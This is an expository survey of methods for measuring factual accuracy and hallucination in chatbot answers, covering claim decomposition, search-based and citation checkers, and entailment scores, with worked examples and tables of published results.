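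For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the fact-checking charity Full Fact asked several leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks in 2026. The questions ranged from simple facts to voter identification and support for asylum seekers. Staff annotated the responses by hand against benchmark answers they had written. They assessed whether each response was accurate and current, gave its sources, stayed consistent from day to day and treated civic questions fairly.

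Many of the answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the central false claim behind any of the more sensitive questions. But some presented old information as current or missed a change in policy. Several gave one nation's rule as if it applied across the UK, when the rules differ between its four nations. In a strict three-way grading scheme, such an answer would be correct or incorrect depending on which nation the question writer had in mind.

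In a handful of cases, the same chatbot gave clearly inconsistent answers to the same question, and one chatbot stopped giving a coherent answer at all. The project has only 22 questions, too few to give a reliable overall error rate no matter how often it repeats them. But repeating the questions shows how stable a chatbot's answers are, which asking each question once can't show.

### Asking easy questions repeatedly

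*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) bases its scores on this kind of repetition. Google DeepMind released the exam in November 2026. It has 544 prompts in families of four similar ones, and its tasks, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam, are easy for people. Each family started from a prompt that at least one leading model had failed at least once in four attempts.

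The five best models got 96–98% of single attempts right, and all five had a perfect score when one success per family was enough. When they had to succeed consistently across repeated runs and similar prompts, their average fell to 85.8%. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first on this measure with 92.4%, followed by GPT-6.2 Sol and Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

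Most of the exam doesn't test factual knowledge, and 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images. But the same reasoning applies to factual questions. If a model answers a question correctly 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get four correct answers in a row only 89% of the time. A benchmark that asks each question once can't distinguish a model that always fails on the same 3% of questions from one that has a 3% chance of failing on any question. Users could learn which subjects to avoid with the first model but would have to check every answer from the second.

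### What short answers reveal about long ones

Wei and colleagues left open whether models that answer short questions accurately also write accurate long responses. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) tested this by asking models for the same facts both ways. The researchers chose 600 Wikipedia articles, half of them among the most viewed and half among the least. For each article, a language model wrote five short questions and one longer request covering the same five facts. The researchers checked these by hand and gave them to 16 small open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters.

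Each model was right in one format and wrong in the other for 22–27% of the facts. Usually it was right when the question stood alone and wrong in the longer answer. The remaining 73–78% counts as agreement, but every model got more of these facts wrong both times than right both times.

Some of the disagreement probably comes from the judge, which differed from a human annotator on 8.0% of the short responses and 5.2% of the long ones. If those were independent errors by the judge, a measured disagreement of 25% would correspond to a real disagreement of about 17%, so the result for roughly one fact in six would still depend on how the evaluator asked for it.

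Accuracy in the longer answers fell steadily, from 51.3% for the first fact requested to 30.1% for the fifth. After four correct facts, the next was correct 57% of the time, compared with 24% after three wrong ones. The researchers interpret this as momentum, with each error making the next more likely.

The streaks could have a simpler explanation. Suppose a model knows 60% of the facts about popular subjects and 20% of those about obscure ones, and its answers don't affect each other. Four correct answers in a row then almost certainly mean the subject is popular, so the next answer will be correct about 60% of the time. After three wrong answers, the subject is probably obscure, and the next answer will be correct about 24% of the time. These rates are close to the measured values, so the streaks are weak evidence that errors cause further errors. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form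 Factuality* (2025) also found that precision declines as responses get longer, but that errors have only a weak and brief effect on later text.

Both results suggest that models are more accurate when they answer short questions than when they give the same facts in a long response. The gap may differ for the much larger models that most people now use.

Models often have far lower error rates in long responses than on short-question tests. GPT-4o answered 60.8% of SimpleQA incorrectly, yet Zhao and colleagues found support for about 92% of the claims in its paragraphs on names from real conversations. SimpleQA's writers deliberately looked for questions that OpenAI's models got wrong. A request for a paragraph also doesn't specify which facts to include, so a model can use well-known ones and leave out a date that it would have to give in answer to a short question. To measure a paragraph's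 accuracy, evaluators have to check the claims it contains.

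## Splitting long text into claims

A long response can be right about most things and wrong about a few, so a single verdict on the whole response reveals little. Judging each sentence helps only partly. In the ChatGPT biographies that Min and colleagues studied in 2023, the average sentence contained 4.4 pieces of information, and 40% of sentences mixed supported and unsupported ones. Annotators tend to disagree about what it means to label such sentences "partly supported". If any error makes a sentence wrong, a biography with one error in every sentence scores zero, the same as one that is entirely invented. Most evaluators therefore split the text into claims and check each one.

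### FActScore

Most later methods follow FActScore, the method that Min and colleagues introduced. It splits a response into "atomic facts", which they define as short sentences that each convey one piece of information. A language model does this one sentence at a time. Its prompt contains several worked examples and the instruction "Please breakdown the following sentence into independent facts". The evaluator then checks each fact against Wikipedia. The score of a response *y* is

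*f*(*y*) = supported facts in *y* ÷ all facts in *y*,

and a model's FActScore is the average of *f*(*y*) over the prompts it answers.

The formula assumes that nobody could dispute whether Wikipedia supports a fact, that Wikipedia doesn't contradict itself, and that all facts matter equally. A wrong middle name therefore lowers the score as much as a wrong cause of death. The researchers chose biographies because they roughly meet these assumptions.

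In the human study, annotators corrected splits made by InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model. Other annotators labelled each fact as supported, not supported or irrelevant to the prompt. The work cost $4 per biography, and pairs of annotators agreed on 88–96% of the labels. The last column below is recalculated from the published label shares.

| System (2023) | Facts per biography | FActScore | Score without irrelevant facts |
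|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 26.3 | 42.5% | about 49% |
| ChatGPT | 34.7 | 58.3% | about 65% |
| Perplexity AI | 40.8 | 71.5% | about 85% |

Irrelevant facts count against a system even if they are true. This lowered Perplexity's score the most because it often copied search results that had little to do with the person.

The researchers also automated the check by retrieving Wikipedia passages and asking a language model whether each fact was true. One version came within 0.4 points of the human score for ChatGPT but was 9.9 points too low for Perplexity.

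The method is still in use. *OpenFActScore* (2025) is an open-source version, and *FACTCORRECTOR* (Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti and colleagues, 2026) splits responses into atomic units before correcting their errors.

### One sentence, three splits

*A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (Wanner, Ebner and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with the invented sentence "Charles Babbage was a French mathematician, philosopher, and food critic." Babbage was a mathematician and philosopher, but he was English and was not a food critic.

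| Split | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | none | French mathematician; philosopher and food critic | 0 of 2 (0%) |
| Fine | mathematician; philosopher | French; food critic | 2 of 4 (50%) |
| Overlapping | mathematician; philosopher | French; French mathematician; food critic; philosopher and food critic | 2 of 6 (33%) |

The coarse and fine splits come from their paper. They found that FActScore's prompt often produces a series of claims that each add a detail to the last, and the overlapping split imitates this. In that split, both of the sentence's errors count twice.

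The definition of an atomic fact doesn't determine which split is right, because almost any claim can be divided further. For example, Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, split "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" until they reach "California exists".

Real methods for splitting text differ just as much. Wanner and colleagues ran several of them on the same biographies, written by 12 models about 500 people. Depending on the method, the number of claims that followed from the original text ranged from 20 to 42 per biography, and the FActScore changed too. The worked examples in the prompt seemed to matter more than the wording of the instruction. In *Factcheck-Bench* (2023), ChatGPT and human annotators produced different numbers of claims for 66 of 277 sentences, and ChatGPT produced more for 48 of those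 66. The same method also often returns a different list of claims on a second run.

### Trivial and repeated claims

*VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) reports that SAFE, the search-based checker, produced claims such as "3.2 is a number". SAFE also split one remark about Longwood House into four claims: that it is a place, a Napoleonic museum, one of the best such museums, and one of the best in the world. If the house weren't a museum, that single error would make three of the four claims false.

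Trivial claims usually raise the score. Adding "Babbage was a person" and "Babbage had an occupation" to the fine split raises its score from 50% to 67%, although the sentence is no more accurate. In *CORE*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested how much this could inflate scores by training two models, one of them GPT-2 from 2019, to write biographies full of obvious or repeated statements.

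| Biographies | FActScore | FActScore with Core |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, ordinary | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral-7B, trained to state the obvious | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral-7B, trained to repeat itself | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, trained to state the obvious | 82.2% | 0.7% |

Core is a filter that selects claims before the checking step. It first gives each claim *i* a weight *w*ᵢ for how informative it is. The weight is roughly −log *P*, where *P* is the probability of the claim given only stock statements such as "this is a person" and "this person is famous". An obvious claim has a *P* near 1 and a weight near 0. Core then chooses the set of claims that maximises

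*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ,

where *x*ᵢ is 1 if it keeps claim *i* and 0 if it drops it. It can't keep two claims if one implies the other, and a minimum share of the chosen claims must follow from the original text.

This prevents double counting but doesn't determine how large a claim should be. In the overlapping Babbage split, Core could keep "French mathematician" or the pair "French" and "mathematician", but not all three. The same choice arises for "philosopher and food critic". Depending on the weights, the sentence could still score anywhere from 0% to 50%.

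The Core filter changes scores little on text that nobody has padded. In *DnDScore*, Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze (2024) applied it to claims from the original FActScore biographies. It removed 38% to 52% of the claims, depending on how they had split the text, but lowered the FActScore by only 0.5 to 3.7 points. The filter matters most when developers train a model to score well on the metric, since the model can then learn to pad its answers.

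### Opinions, advice and stories

FActScore treats every statement as a factual claim, which causes some problems even in biographies. Of 30 unsupported Perplexity claims that Min and colleagues examined, five were subjective, including praise copied from a newspaper. The problem is much worse in other kinds of text. Song and colleagues found that SAFE extracted "My grandpa assembled a TV" from a personal anecdote. No search could confirm that claim, so it would lower the text's score.

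VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims, skipping advice, fiction and opinion. It found 0.03 verifiable claims per sentence in short stories and 2.31 in continuations of non-fiction books. Each claim describes one event or state, along with the details needed to identify it, so "Jensen Huang founded NVIDIA in 1993 in California, U.S." remains a single claim. The extracting model also reads up to three sentences before the target sentence and one after it so that it can replace pronouns with names.

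Three annotators compared claim lists from VeriScore and SAFE and preferred SAFE's in only 26 of 360 judgments. However, the test setup favoured VeriScore because the researchers told annotators to prefer lists with little unverifiable content and left out SAFE's last step, which removes irrelevant claims.

Keeping details together also has a drawback, because one unconfirmed detail leaves the whole claim unconfirmed. When annotators compared 320 VeriScore claims with search results, they found 55% supported and 3% contradicted. For another 40%, the results neither supported nor contradicted some part of the claim. VeriScore counts both the contradicted and the inconclusive claims as unsupported. It then combines precision with a stand-in for recall in a score called F1@K. Researchers still use VeriScore. For example, *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses it as the main metric, with GPT-5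 as the underlying model.

### Missing names and context

Taking a claim out of its paragraph can make it impossible to check. In the *DnDScore* study, FActScore's checker marked "She has appeared in several television series" as false, but marked it true when "Susan Sarandon" replaced "She".

A name may not be enough to identify a claim's subject either. In *Molecular Facts*, Gunjal and Durrett (2024) discuss a claim that Ann Jansson won a medal at the 1986 European Athletics Championships. If the claim comes from a biography of the Swedish footballer of that name, a page about another Ann Jansson could appear to confirm it. Adding "the Swedish footballer" helps prevent this. Adding her date of birth and club as well would make the claim harder to confirm, because a page that confirmed the medal might not mention them. A "molecular fact" therefore contains just enough context to identify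 its subject.

They tested this on 726 claims from biographies of people who share a name. A verdict counted as correct only if it matched the human label and was based on the right person's page.

| Version of the claim | Correct verdicts | Correct on unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic fact, unchanged | 68.7% | 22.4% |
| Rewritten with SAFE's prompt | 73.4% | 31.9% |
| Molecular fact | 74.7% | 38.8% |
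| Rewritten with a simple prompt | 76.2% | 33.6% |

The simple prompt had the highest overall accuracy, but it often added more than necessary. In a separate test with artificial evidence, unnecessary additions led the checker to reject a supported claim in 9.6% of cases with the simple prompt and 1.7% with SAFE's. Molecular facts did best on unsupported claims, though the checker still got most of those wrong.

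DnDScore gives the checker both a short claim and a rewritten version of it. The checker judges only the short claim and uses the rewrite as context. This helps when the rewrite introduces a mistake. In one case, the rewrite gave the wrestler Fuerza Guerrera another wrestler's real name, which made the true claim that he began a wrestling career look false. Given both versions, the checker marked the claim as true. Compared with checking the short claims alone, the method changed 17% of verdicts, nearly all from false to true.

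Wanner and colleagues gave the same biographies a score of 33.0% with bare claims and FActScore's checker, 46.0% when they rewrote the claims after splitting, and 61.5% when they rewrote the sentences before splitting them and used DnDScore. The highest score may be inflated, since rewriting first can put the same background fact into several sentences. They didn't compare the scores with human labels, so the results don't establish which is most accurate.

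### Claims the text never made

The model that splits a text into claims can add claims that aren't in the text. One DnDScore split turned a sentence about Liam Neeson's fame in the mid-1990s into eight claims, including one that "mid-1990s" means the years around 1995. When an added claim is wrong, the error counts against the model that wrote the text.

In their earlier paper, Wanner and colleagues recommended dropping every claim that the original sentence doesn't support. This removed 0.2 to 4 claims per biography, depending on the splitting method, and usually raised the score.

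Ambiguous sentences are harder to handle, because a splitter can choose the wrong reading. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example "AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B", which may or may not mean that each company did both. Their method, Claimify, removes unverifiable content, resolves ambiguities using the question and nearby sentences, and then splits what is left. If readers would probably disagree about the meaning, it discards the whole sentence. This avoids counting correct text as an error because of a misreading, but any real error in a discarded sentence is also left out of the score.

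They compared Claimify with three other methods on 396 long answers from Microsoft Copilot. (DnD is the splitting step that the *DnDScore* researchers designed.)

| Method | Claims | Claims that follow from the text | Verifiable content captured | Unverifiable content left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 12,406 | 99.0% | 87.6% | 88.8% |
| VeriScore | 7,420 | 99.2% | 56.1% | 96.9% |
| SAFE | 22,786 | 96.6% | 87.4% | 26.2% |
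| DnD | 27,717 | 89.1% | 92.2% | 19.5% |

VeriScore rarely included an opinion but missed nearly half of the verifiable content. DnD captured the most but produced about 3,000 claims that didn't follow from the text. Claimify had the best balance, although its creators designed the test and used GPT-4o both to extract claims and to grade them. When they checked 80 claims by hand, they disagreed with five of GPT-4o's verdicts on whether a claim followed from the text.

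They also tested whether giving each claim as much context as possible changed its verdict. With Google Search as the source of evidence, the verdict changed for 11.5% of Claimify's claims and 11.9–13.0% of the other methods' claims. Every method therefore left out context that affected some verdicts, and Claimify did so only slightly less often.

### Whether finer splitting improves verification

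Splitting shows where an error is, but it doesn't always make the verdicts more accurate. *MiniCheck* (2024) compared checking whole claims with checking their parts. Splitting made almost no difference for GPT-4 and had mixed effects on smaller specialised checkers, while multiplying the cost by two to four. In *QuanTemp* (2024), breaking numerical claims into questions did improve verification, especially for partly correct claims, because it led to better evidence.

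*The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) offers an explanation that fits both results. Splitting helped when each part of a claim had its own evidence, but when all the parts shared evidence retrieved for the whole claim, it didn't help and could make the verdicts worse.

The score also depends on how the verdicts on individual claims are combined. Many tests count a sentence as supported only if all its claims are, so one wrong rejection by the verifier (the model that checks the claims) is enough to reject a true sentence. If the verifier wrongly rejects 5% of true claims, independently of one another, it will reject a true sentence with eleven claims 43% of the time. FActScore averages over claims instead, so each wrong rejection affects only one claim in the average.

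The best claim size also depends on the verifier. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) found that verifiers don't necessarily perform best on the smallest claims. Its method, DyDecomp, uses reinforcement learning (rewarding a model for good results) to learn when to split a claim further. *CREDENCE* (2026) instead sets formal limits on splitting.

In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model to split text into claims, first on splits made by a much larger model and then with reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning rewarded correct formatting, claims that met a quality checklist, and splits that led the verifier to the right verdict. The researchers measured verification by macro-F1, which weights performance on supported and unsupported text equally.

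| Splitting method | Average claims | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| DyDecomp | 1.7 | 65.9% |
| FActScore's prompt | 22.9 | 65.5% |
| VeriScore's prompt | 8.3 | 69.8% |
| Trained splitter | 8.1 | 71.75% |

The methods with the fewest and the most claims did worst, but the table doesn't isolate the effect of claim size because the prompts also differed in other ways and DyDecomp used a different verifier. The trained splitter's lead over VeriScore's prompt was only two points. The splitter had also learned from the verifier used in the test, so the gain might not carry over to another one.

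*ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) splits only sentences that seem too complex to judge whole. It draws a graph of each sentence, linking two entities when the sentence states a checkable connection between them. If the graph is connected and no two entities are more than three links apart, the verifier judges the sentence whole. Otherwise, it judges each link separately, with the full sentence as context. One refuted link makes the sentence false. If the evidence leaves some links undecided, ElementCheck rewrites them as fuller claims and searches again.

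To test it, they matched human-checked claims to 5,020 sentences from 380 responses. On this set and two specialist ones, ElementCheck had the best average score with five different underlying models. Of the graphs that were in one piece, 88.6% met the three-link limit, so most of those sentences didn't need splitting. But ElementCheck gives one verdict per sentence, so its error rates aren't comparable with FActScore's. It would mark the whole Babbage sentence false, even though the sentence got two things right.

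## Checking claims against retrieved evidence

After splitting a response into claims, an evaluator has to find evidence for each one, because people who ask a chatbot an open question rarely supply a source document. Automatic methods usually do this with a search engine. The best-known one is SAFE, released with LongFact in 2024, and Fan and colleagues note that most studies still use it.

### One claim, five searches

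The invented biography of Ilse Varnholt said that a bridge won her a national medal, which the encyclopedia entry didn't mention. Suppose the claim is true, but the only record of it is halfway down a long page in a newspaper archive. SAFE would check it like this:

1. A language model rewrites the claim to stand alone ("The Rovsund Bridge won Ilse Varnholt a national medal") and checks that it is relevant to the original question.
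2. The model writes a search query, such as "Ilse Varnholt national medal", and SAFE sends it to Google through a commercial service called Serper.
3. Serper returns snippets, the line or two of text that appears under each search result. Here they give the bridge's length and opening date.
4. The model reads the snippets and writes another query, perhaps "Rovsund Bridge 1958 engineering award". SAFE runs five searches in all, even if the first one settles the matter.
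5. The model reasons about everything it has collected and decides whether the results support the claim.

One of the searches may well return the archive page. But if its snippet shows only a headline about traffic, the model gets no text that mentions a medal, and SAFE marks a true claim as unsupported. SAFE can also mark a false claim as supported when an ambiguous snippet seems to confirm it.

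Fan and colleagues changed two of these steps in the judge they built for *HalluHard*. After each search, a model decides whether the evidence is sufficient or another query is needed, up to a limit of five. The judge also opens the results, typically up to two web pages and one PDF per search. It then splits the text into blocks and keeps those most relevant to the claim, up to about 1,500 words. This judge would probably find Varnholt's medal if it kept the right block.

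### SAFE against crowd annotators

*Long-form factuality in large language models* compared SAFE's verdicts with those of crowdsourced annotators on about 16,000 claims. The two agreed on 72%. In a random sample of 100 disagreements, the researchers judged SAFE to be right in 76. SAFE also cost less than a twentieth as much as the annotators.

With only 100 cases, the 76% could plausibly be anywhere from 67% to 83%, but even at the low end SAFE is right more often than the annotators. If the annotators were right in the other 24 cases, SAFE alone was right on about 21% of all the claims and the annotators alone on about 7%, which makes SAFE about 15 percentage points more accurate. The claims on which they agreed don't affect this difference, because any mistakes there count equally against both.

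But the sample can't establish how accurate SAFE is. Its accuracy was about 93% if every shared verdict was right, but 86% if one in ten was wrong. Shared mistakes are quite possible, because a misleading source can lead a person and a model to the same wrong verdict. The 76% also doesn't separate true claims that SAFE rejected from false ones that it accepted. Those two kinds of error partly cancel in a hallucination rate, so a checker that makes both can give a better estimate than a more accurate checker whose errors are all of one kind.

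Fan and colleagues later tested SAFE on harder material. Two postgraduate students spent around ten hours labelling whether the cited source supported each of roughly 120 claims about academic papers. The table shows how often each checker agreed with their consensus.

| Comparison | Agreement on support |
|---|---|
| One student with the other | 92.5% |
| *HalluHard* judge | 87.9% |
| OpenAI model with its own web search | 84.9% |
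| SAFE | 81.8% |

The *HalluHard* judge took about as long as the OpenAI model and cost about a third as much. Its lead over SAFE is only about seven claims, from ten responses in a single field, so this is modest evidence that reading whole documents helps. Even at 88% agreement, the disagreements would shift a measured rate by 12 points if they all went in one direction.

### When the search finds nothing

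The main weakness of SAFE is that a true claim for which it finds no evidence gets the same label as a false one. If *t* is the share of a response's claims that are true, *r* is the chance that the checker finds support for a true claim, and the checker never accepts a false claim, then

measured hallucination rate = 1 − *tr*.

Suppose a model is right 98% of the time on every subject. If the checker finds support for 99% of the model's true claims about famous people, the measured error rate for those claims is 3%. If it finds support for only 80% of the model's true claims about obscure people, the measured error rate is 22%. Models do make more errors about obscure subjects, but with this checker the measured rate would rise steeply even if they didn't.

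One remedy is to retrieve full web pages instead of relying on search snippets. Wan, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *FASTFACT*, found that a snippet averaged 24 words and a full page about 7,000. Their checker, FastFact, downloads the pages and picks out the most relevant passages. This won't help when the evidence is behind a paywall or not online.

Another remedy is to use more labels. FastFact can mark a claim as supported, refuted, having conflicting evidence, having insufficient evidence, or unverifiable. However, its score counts refuted claims and those with conflicting or insufficient evidence as non-supported.

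FastFact's human evaluation suggests why builders like to merge the labels for refuted and unconfirmed claims. The checker gave the same label as human annotators to 85.3% of claims, and agreement rose to 92.9% after merging, so about half of the disagreements were about why a claim lacked support. On biographies, agreement rose more, from 68.7% to 87.5%. Merging makes the checker look more reliable by removing the distinction it most often gets wrong, but that distinction matters most to anyone who wants to know how often a model makes false claims. Publishing separate rates for the two labels would at least let readers see the range of possible error rates.

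### Where the evidence comes from

| Evidence source | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | An evaluator can save a fixed copy, so the evidence stays the same | It omits many subjects that people ask about |
| Open web search | It covers far more subjects | Quality varies and results change |
| Curated database | If the database is complete, a missing entry shows that a claim is false | It covers one kind of fact |
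| Full documents | They contain details that snippets leave out | They take longer to retrieve and read, and some are inaccessible |

The third row shows a way to avoid the problem of missing evidence. A web search that finds no mention of a medal proves little, but if a software package isn't in the official registry, trying to install it from there will fail.

*HALoGEN* (Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 10,923 prompts in nine domains, including programming, scientific attribution and summarization. Each domain has its own automatic verifier, which splits responses into small units and checks them against a high-quality source for that domain. The researchers designed the verifiers for high precision, meaning that few of the units they flag should be correct.

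One study checked about 150,000 responses from 14 models, using a separate verifier and source for each domain. Even among the best models, the share of hallucinated units reached 86% in some domains. Those models are now old, so the figure is a poor guide to current ones. The differences in verifiers and sources also make rates hard to compare across domains.

Checking a claim against the wrong source can create errors. Fan and colleagues found that checking code one function call at a time was unreliable, because a response may define a function and then call it. A web search for that function returns nothing, so the checker wrongly reports a hallucination. The researchers therefore gave their judge the whole response.

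### Errors that the web repeats

A checker that relies on web pages will repeat their mistakes. Ravichander and colleagues sort hallucinations by likely origin: the model recalled its training data incorrectly, the training data were wrong, or the model made something up. Errors that come from wrong training data are probably the hardest for a web search to catch, because the page with the original error may still be online and appear to support the claim. Finding the claim on more pages adds little evidence if they copied it from the first.

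Pages written by language models can make the check circular. Suppose a chatbot invents an award for Varnholt and someone publishes the text. A year later, a checker could find that page and accept the same false claim from a newer version of the chatbot. The measured hallucination rate would fall even though the newer version was no more accurate.

Evaluators can limit the search to trusted sites or older pages, but this also excludes some good evidence. For legal claims, *HalluHard* instructs its judge to prefer official court websites and official collections of statutes, and to use reputable legal databases as secondary confirmation.

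Results can also change between runs on the same text because search rankings shift, pages disappear, and the model may word its queries differently. *HalluHard* provides some indirect evidence that short-term variation mostly averages out. Fan and colleagues repeated the test on two models at different temperatures, a setting that controls randomness, so each run involved new responses. The average hallucination rate was 77.1%, 77.2% and 77.5% for GLM-4.7, an open model, and 60.0% and 59.6% for Claude Opus 4.5. Rates within single domains varied more, with GLM's rate on legal questions ranging from 64.6% to 69.4%.

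These runs can't show how much the results would drift over months. To compare a new model with one tested last year, an evaluator would do better to recheck the old responses alongside the new ones, or to have saved the evidence from the first test.

### HalluHard: checking the citations

*HalluHard* avoids part of the search problem by prompting the model to put a citation next to each factual statement. It has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on law, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on code. Half the questions on research papers come from papers cited between 5 and 30 times, and half from papers cited more than 1,000 times. After each of the first two answers, a second language model plays the user and asks a follow-up question, so each conversation has three turns.

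To limit costs, Fan and colleagues used 100 questions from each of the first three domains and checked up to five claims per response. For each claim, the judge checks whether the citation matches a real source and whether that source supports what the model wrote. A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination. One of their examples is the claim that SimpleQA covers "time-sensitive knowledge". The citation is correct, but SimpleQA's writers had to choose questions whose answers would not change.

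A claim fails if the cited source supports only part of it. A true claim also fails if the model cites the wrong source. But the judge checks only cited claims, so a model could lower its failure rate by leaving its least reliable statements uncited.

For code, the judge looks for packages that don't exist, imports that don't exist, and calls to invented functions or arguments. One such error makes the whole response a hallucination. These are the results for the two models that the researchers tested both with and without web search (GPT-5.2 in its reasoning mode):

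| Domain | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 with web search | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 33.5% | 35.6% | 44.8% | 33.0% |
| Research | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.0% | 29.6% |
| Medicine | 74.0% | 48.8% | 85.6% | 29.2% |
| Code | 32.2% | 15.8% | 25.7% | 29.0% |
| Average | 53.8% | 38.2% | 60.0% | 30.2% |

The paper's round figure of 30% for both GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 with web search is too low for GPT-5.2. Both models date from late 2025, and stronger ones have since replaced them. The average combines three per-claim rates with one per-response rate, so it has no simple meaning, and the figures for each domain are more useful. Web search greatly reduced hallucinations on research and medical questions, but it slightly raised GPT-5.2's rate in law and Opus 4.5's in code.

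### Invented sources and misdescribed ones

A citation that matches no real source and a real source that doesn't support the claim are different failures, and they call for different checks. A reader can often spot the first by looking up the title. To find the second, someone has to read the source. Fan and colleagues report how often citations failed to match a real source, and subtracting this from the total gives the share of claims that cited a real source without support. For the research questions:

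| Model | No matching source | Real source, no support | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 28.1% | 47.2% | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.2 with web search | 6.4% | 46.2% | 52.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 45.4% | 84.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 7.0% | 22.6% | 29.6% |

For both models, web search removed most of the citations that matched no real source. Among claims whose citation did match a real source, the unsupported share fell from 66% to 49% for GPT-5.2 and from 74% to 24% for Opus 4.5. The share of all GPT-5.2 claims that cited a real source without support hardly changed, because the model also cited more real sources when it could search.

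Fan and colleagues think the two models differ partly because they cite different kinds of sources. With web search, Claude cited more encyclopedic pages and GPT more research papers. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the search results, although the judge could. Opus 4.5's rate may therefore be lower partly because it chose sources it could read.

A claim can be labeled "no matching source" even when the source exists. The judge's instructions for legal claims require every detail of a citation to be right, so a real case cited with the wrong year counts as a failure. Under the same instructions, the judge must not count a claim as a hallucination if a technical problem, such as a "page not found" error, prevents the check. An invented web address would normally produce that error, so some fabricated links could go uncounted.

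The same error can also be counted more than once. Depending on the model, about 3–20% of the incorrect references in the first turn reappeared in later turns.

### Faster checkers

Checking claims one at a time takes many calls to a language model. Wan and colleagues calculate that for a response with *N* sentences and *M* claims, SAFE needs at least *N* + (3 + *k*)*M* calls, where *k* is the number of searches per claim, while VeriScore needs *N* + *M*.

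FastFact saves calls by extracting claims from many sentences at once and skipping the search for some of those claims. As the model extracts each claim, it also labels it before any search, with options such as "supported", "likely supported" and "unsure". FastFact accepts the label without a search only if the label is definite and the model gave it a high enough probability. If FastFact processes *N* sentences *w* at a time, and a share *p* of the *M* claims still needs checking, the total is *N*/*w* + *pM* calls.

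Wan and colleagues examined a 19-sentence response that SAFE had split into 57 claims. The table applies their formulas to that response, with five searches per claim for SAFE and one per claim for the other methods. It assumes FastFact reads the whole response at once and has to look up 40% of the claims.

| Checker | Model calls | Searches |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 475 | 285 |
| VeriScore | 76 | 57 |
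| FastFact | about 24 | about 23 |

The real saving could be larger, because Wan and colleagues judged that SAFE had mishandled 39 of the 57 claims, and extracting claims from longer passages produces fewer repeated or unverifiable ones.

FastFact gave 400 long responses an average score of 0.780, against 0.792 from human annotators. The score combines precision with a penalty for too few or too many supported claims. With the same underlying models, FastFact came closer to the human scores than the slower checkers did. However, the human claim lists appear to be corrected versions of FastFact's own, which would favour it.

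The close match between the averages also hides larger errors that cancel out. On biographies, FastFact's score was much too high, at 0.677 against the human score of 0.522. On HelloBench's open-ended questions and essays, it was too low, at 0.774 against 0.889. One possible reason for the high biography scores is the step that skips the search. If the checking model and the tested model have learned the same false claim about someone, the checker may confirm it from memory.

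VeriFastScore, a faster version of VeriScore, gives a small, specially trained model the whole response along with search results. The model extracts and judges all the claims in one pass. The main test of VeriFastScore measured how closely its scores match VeriScore's. Close agreement can show that it is a good substitute, but a perfect copy of VeriScore would also count every unconfirmed claim as unsupported.

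## Checking text against a supplied document

When a model summarises a report or answers questions about a contract, the evaluator already has the evidence and only needs to decide whether the document supports the text. This measures faithfulness to the document rather than factuality.

### Entailment scores

One text entails another if someone who accepted the first would normally conclude that the second is true. "Varnholt graduated in 1944" entails "Varnholt had graduated by 1950", contradicts "Varnholt graduated in 1946", and is neutral towards "Varnholt won a medal". Researchers have trained classifiers on large collections of sentence pairs labelled with these three relations. These classifiers take two texts and return a probability for each relation.

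A classifier can miss an unsupported sentence when it compares a whole summary with a whole document. *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which a classifier gave a probability of 0.91 that a document entailed a three-sentence summary, although nothing in the document supported the third sentence.

Their method, also called SummaC, compares every sentence of the document with every sentence of the summary. These are the entailment probabilities for the same example:

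| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Document sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Document sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Document sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| **Highest in column** | **0.98** | **0.99** | **0.04** |

The simpler version of SummaC takes the highest probability in each column and averages them:

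(0.98 + 0.99 + 0.04) ÷ 3 = 0.67.

Without the third sentence, the summary would score 0.985. The table also shows which sentence is at fault.

Averaging sentence scores can hide a single error in a longer summary. A summary with nine sentences at 0.98 and one at 0.04 averages 0.89, which is higher than a summary with three sentences at 0.85 each. The lowest sentence score is more useful than the average for checking whether a summary contains any error.

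Taking the highest probability is less reliable for long documents, because each extra sentence gives the classifier another chance to mistake irrelevant text for support. If it made this mistake for 1% of irrelevant sentences, independently, an unsupported claim would pass 28% of the time against a 33-sentence article and 87% of the time against a 200-sentence report. The second version of SummaC relies less on the highest value. It counts how many probabilities in a column fall into each of 50 bands, and a small trained layer converts the counts into a score.

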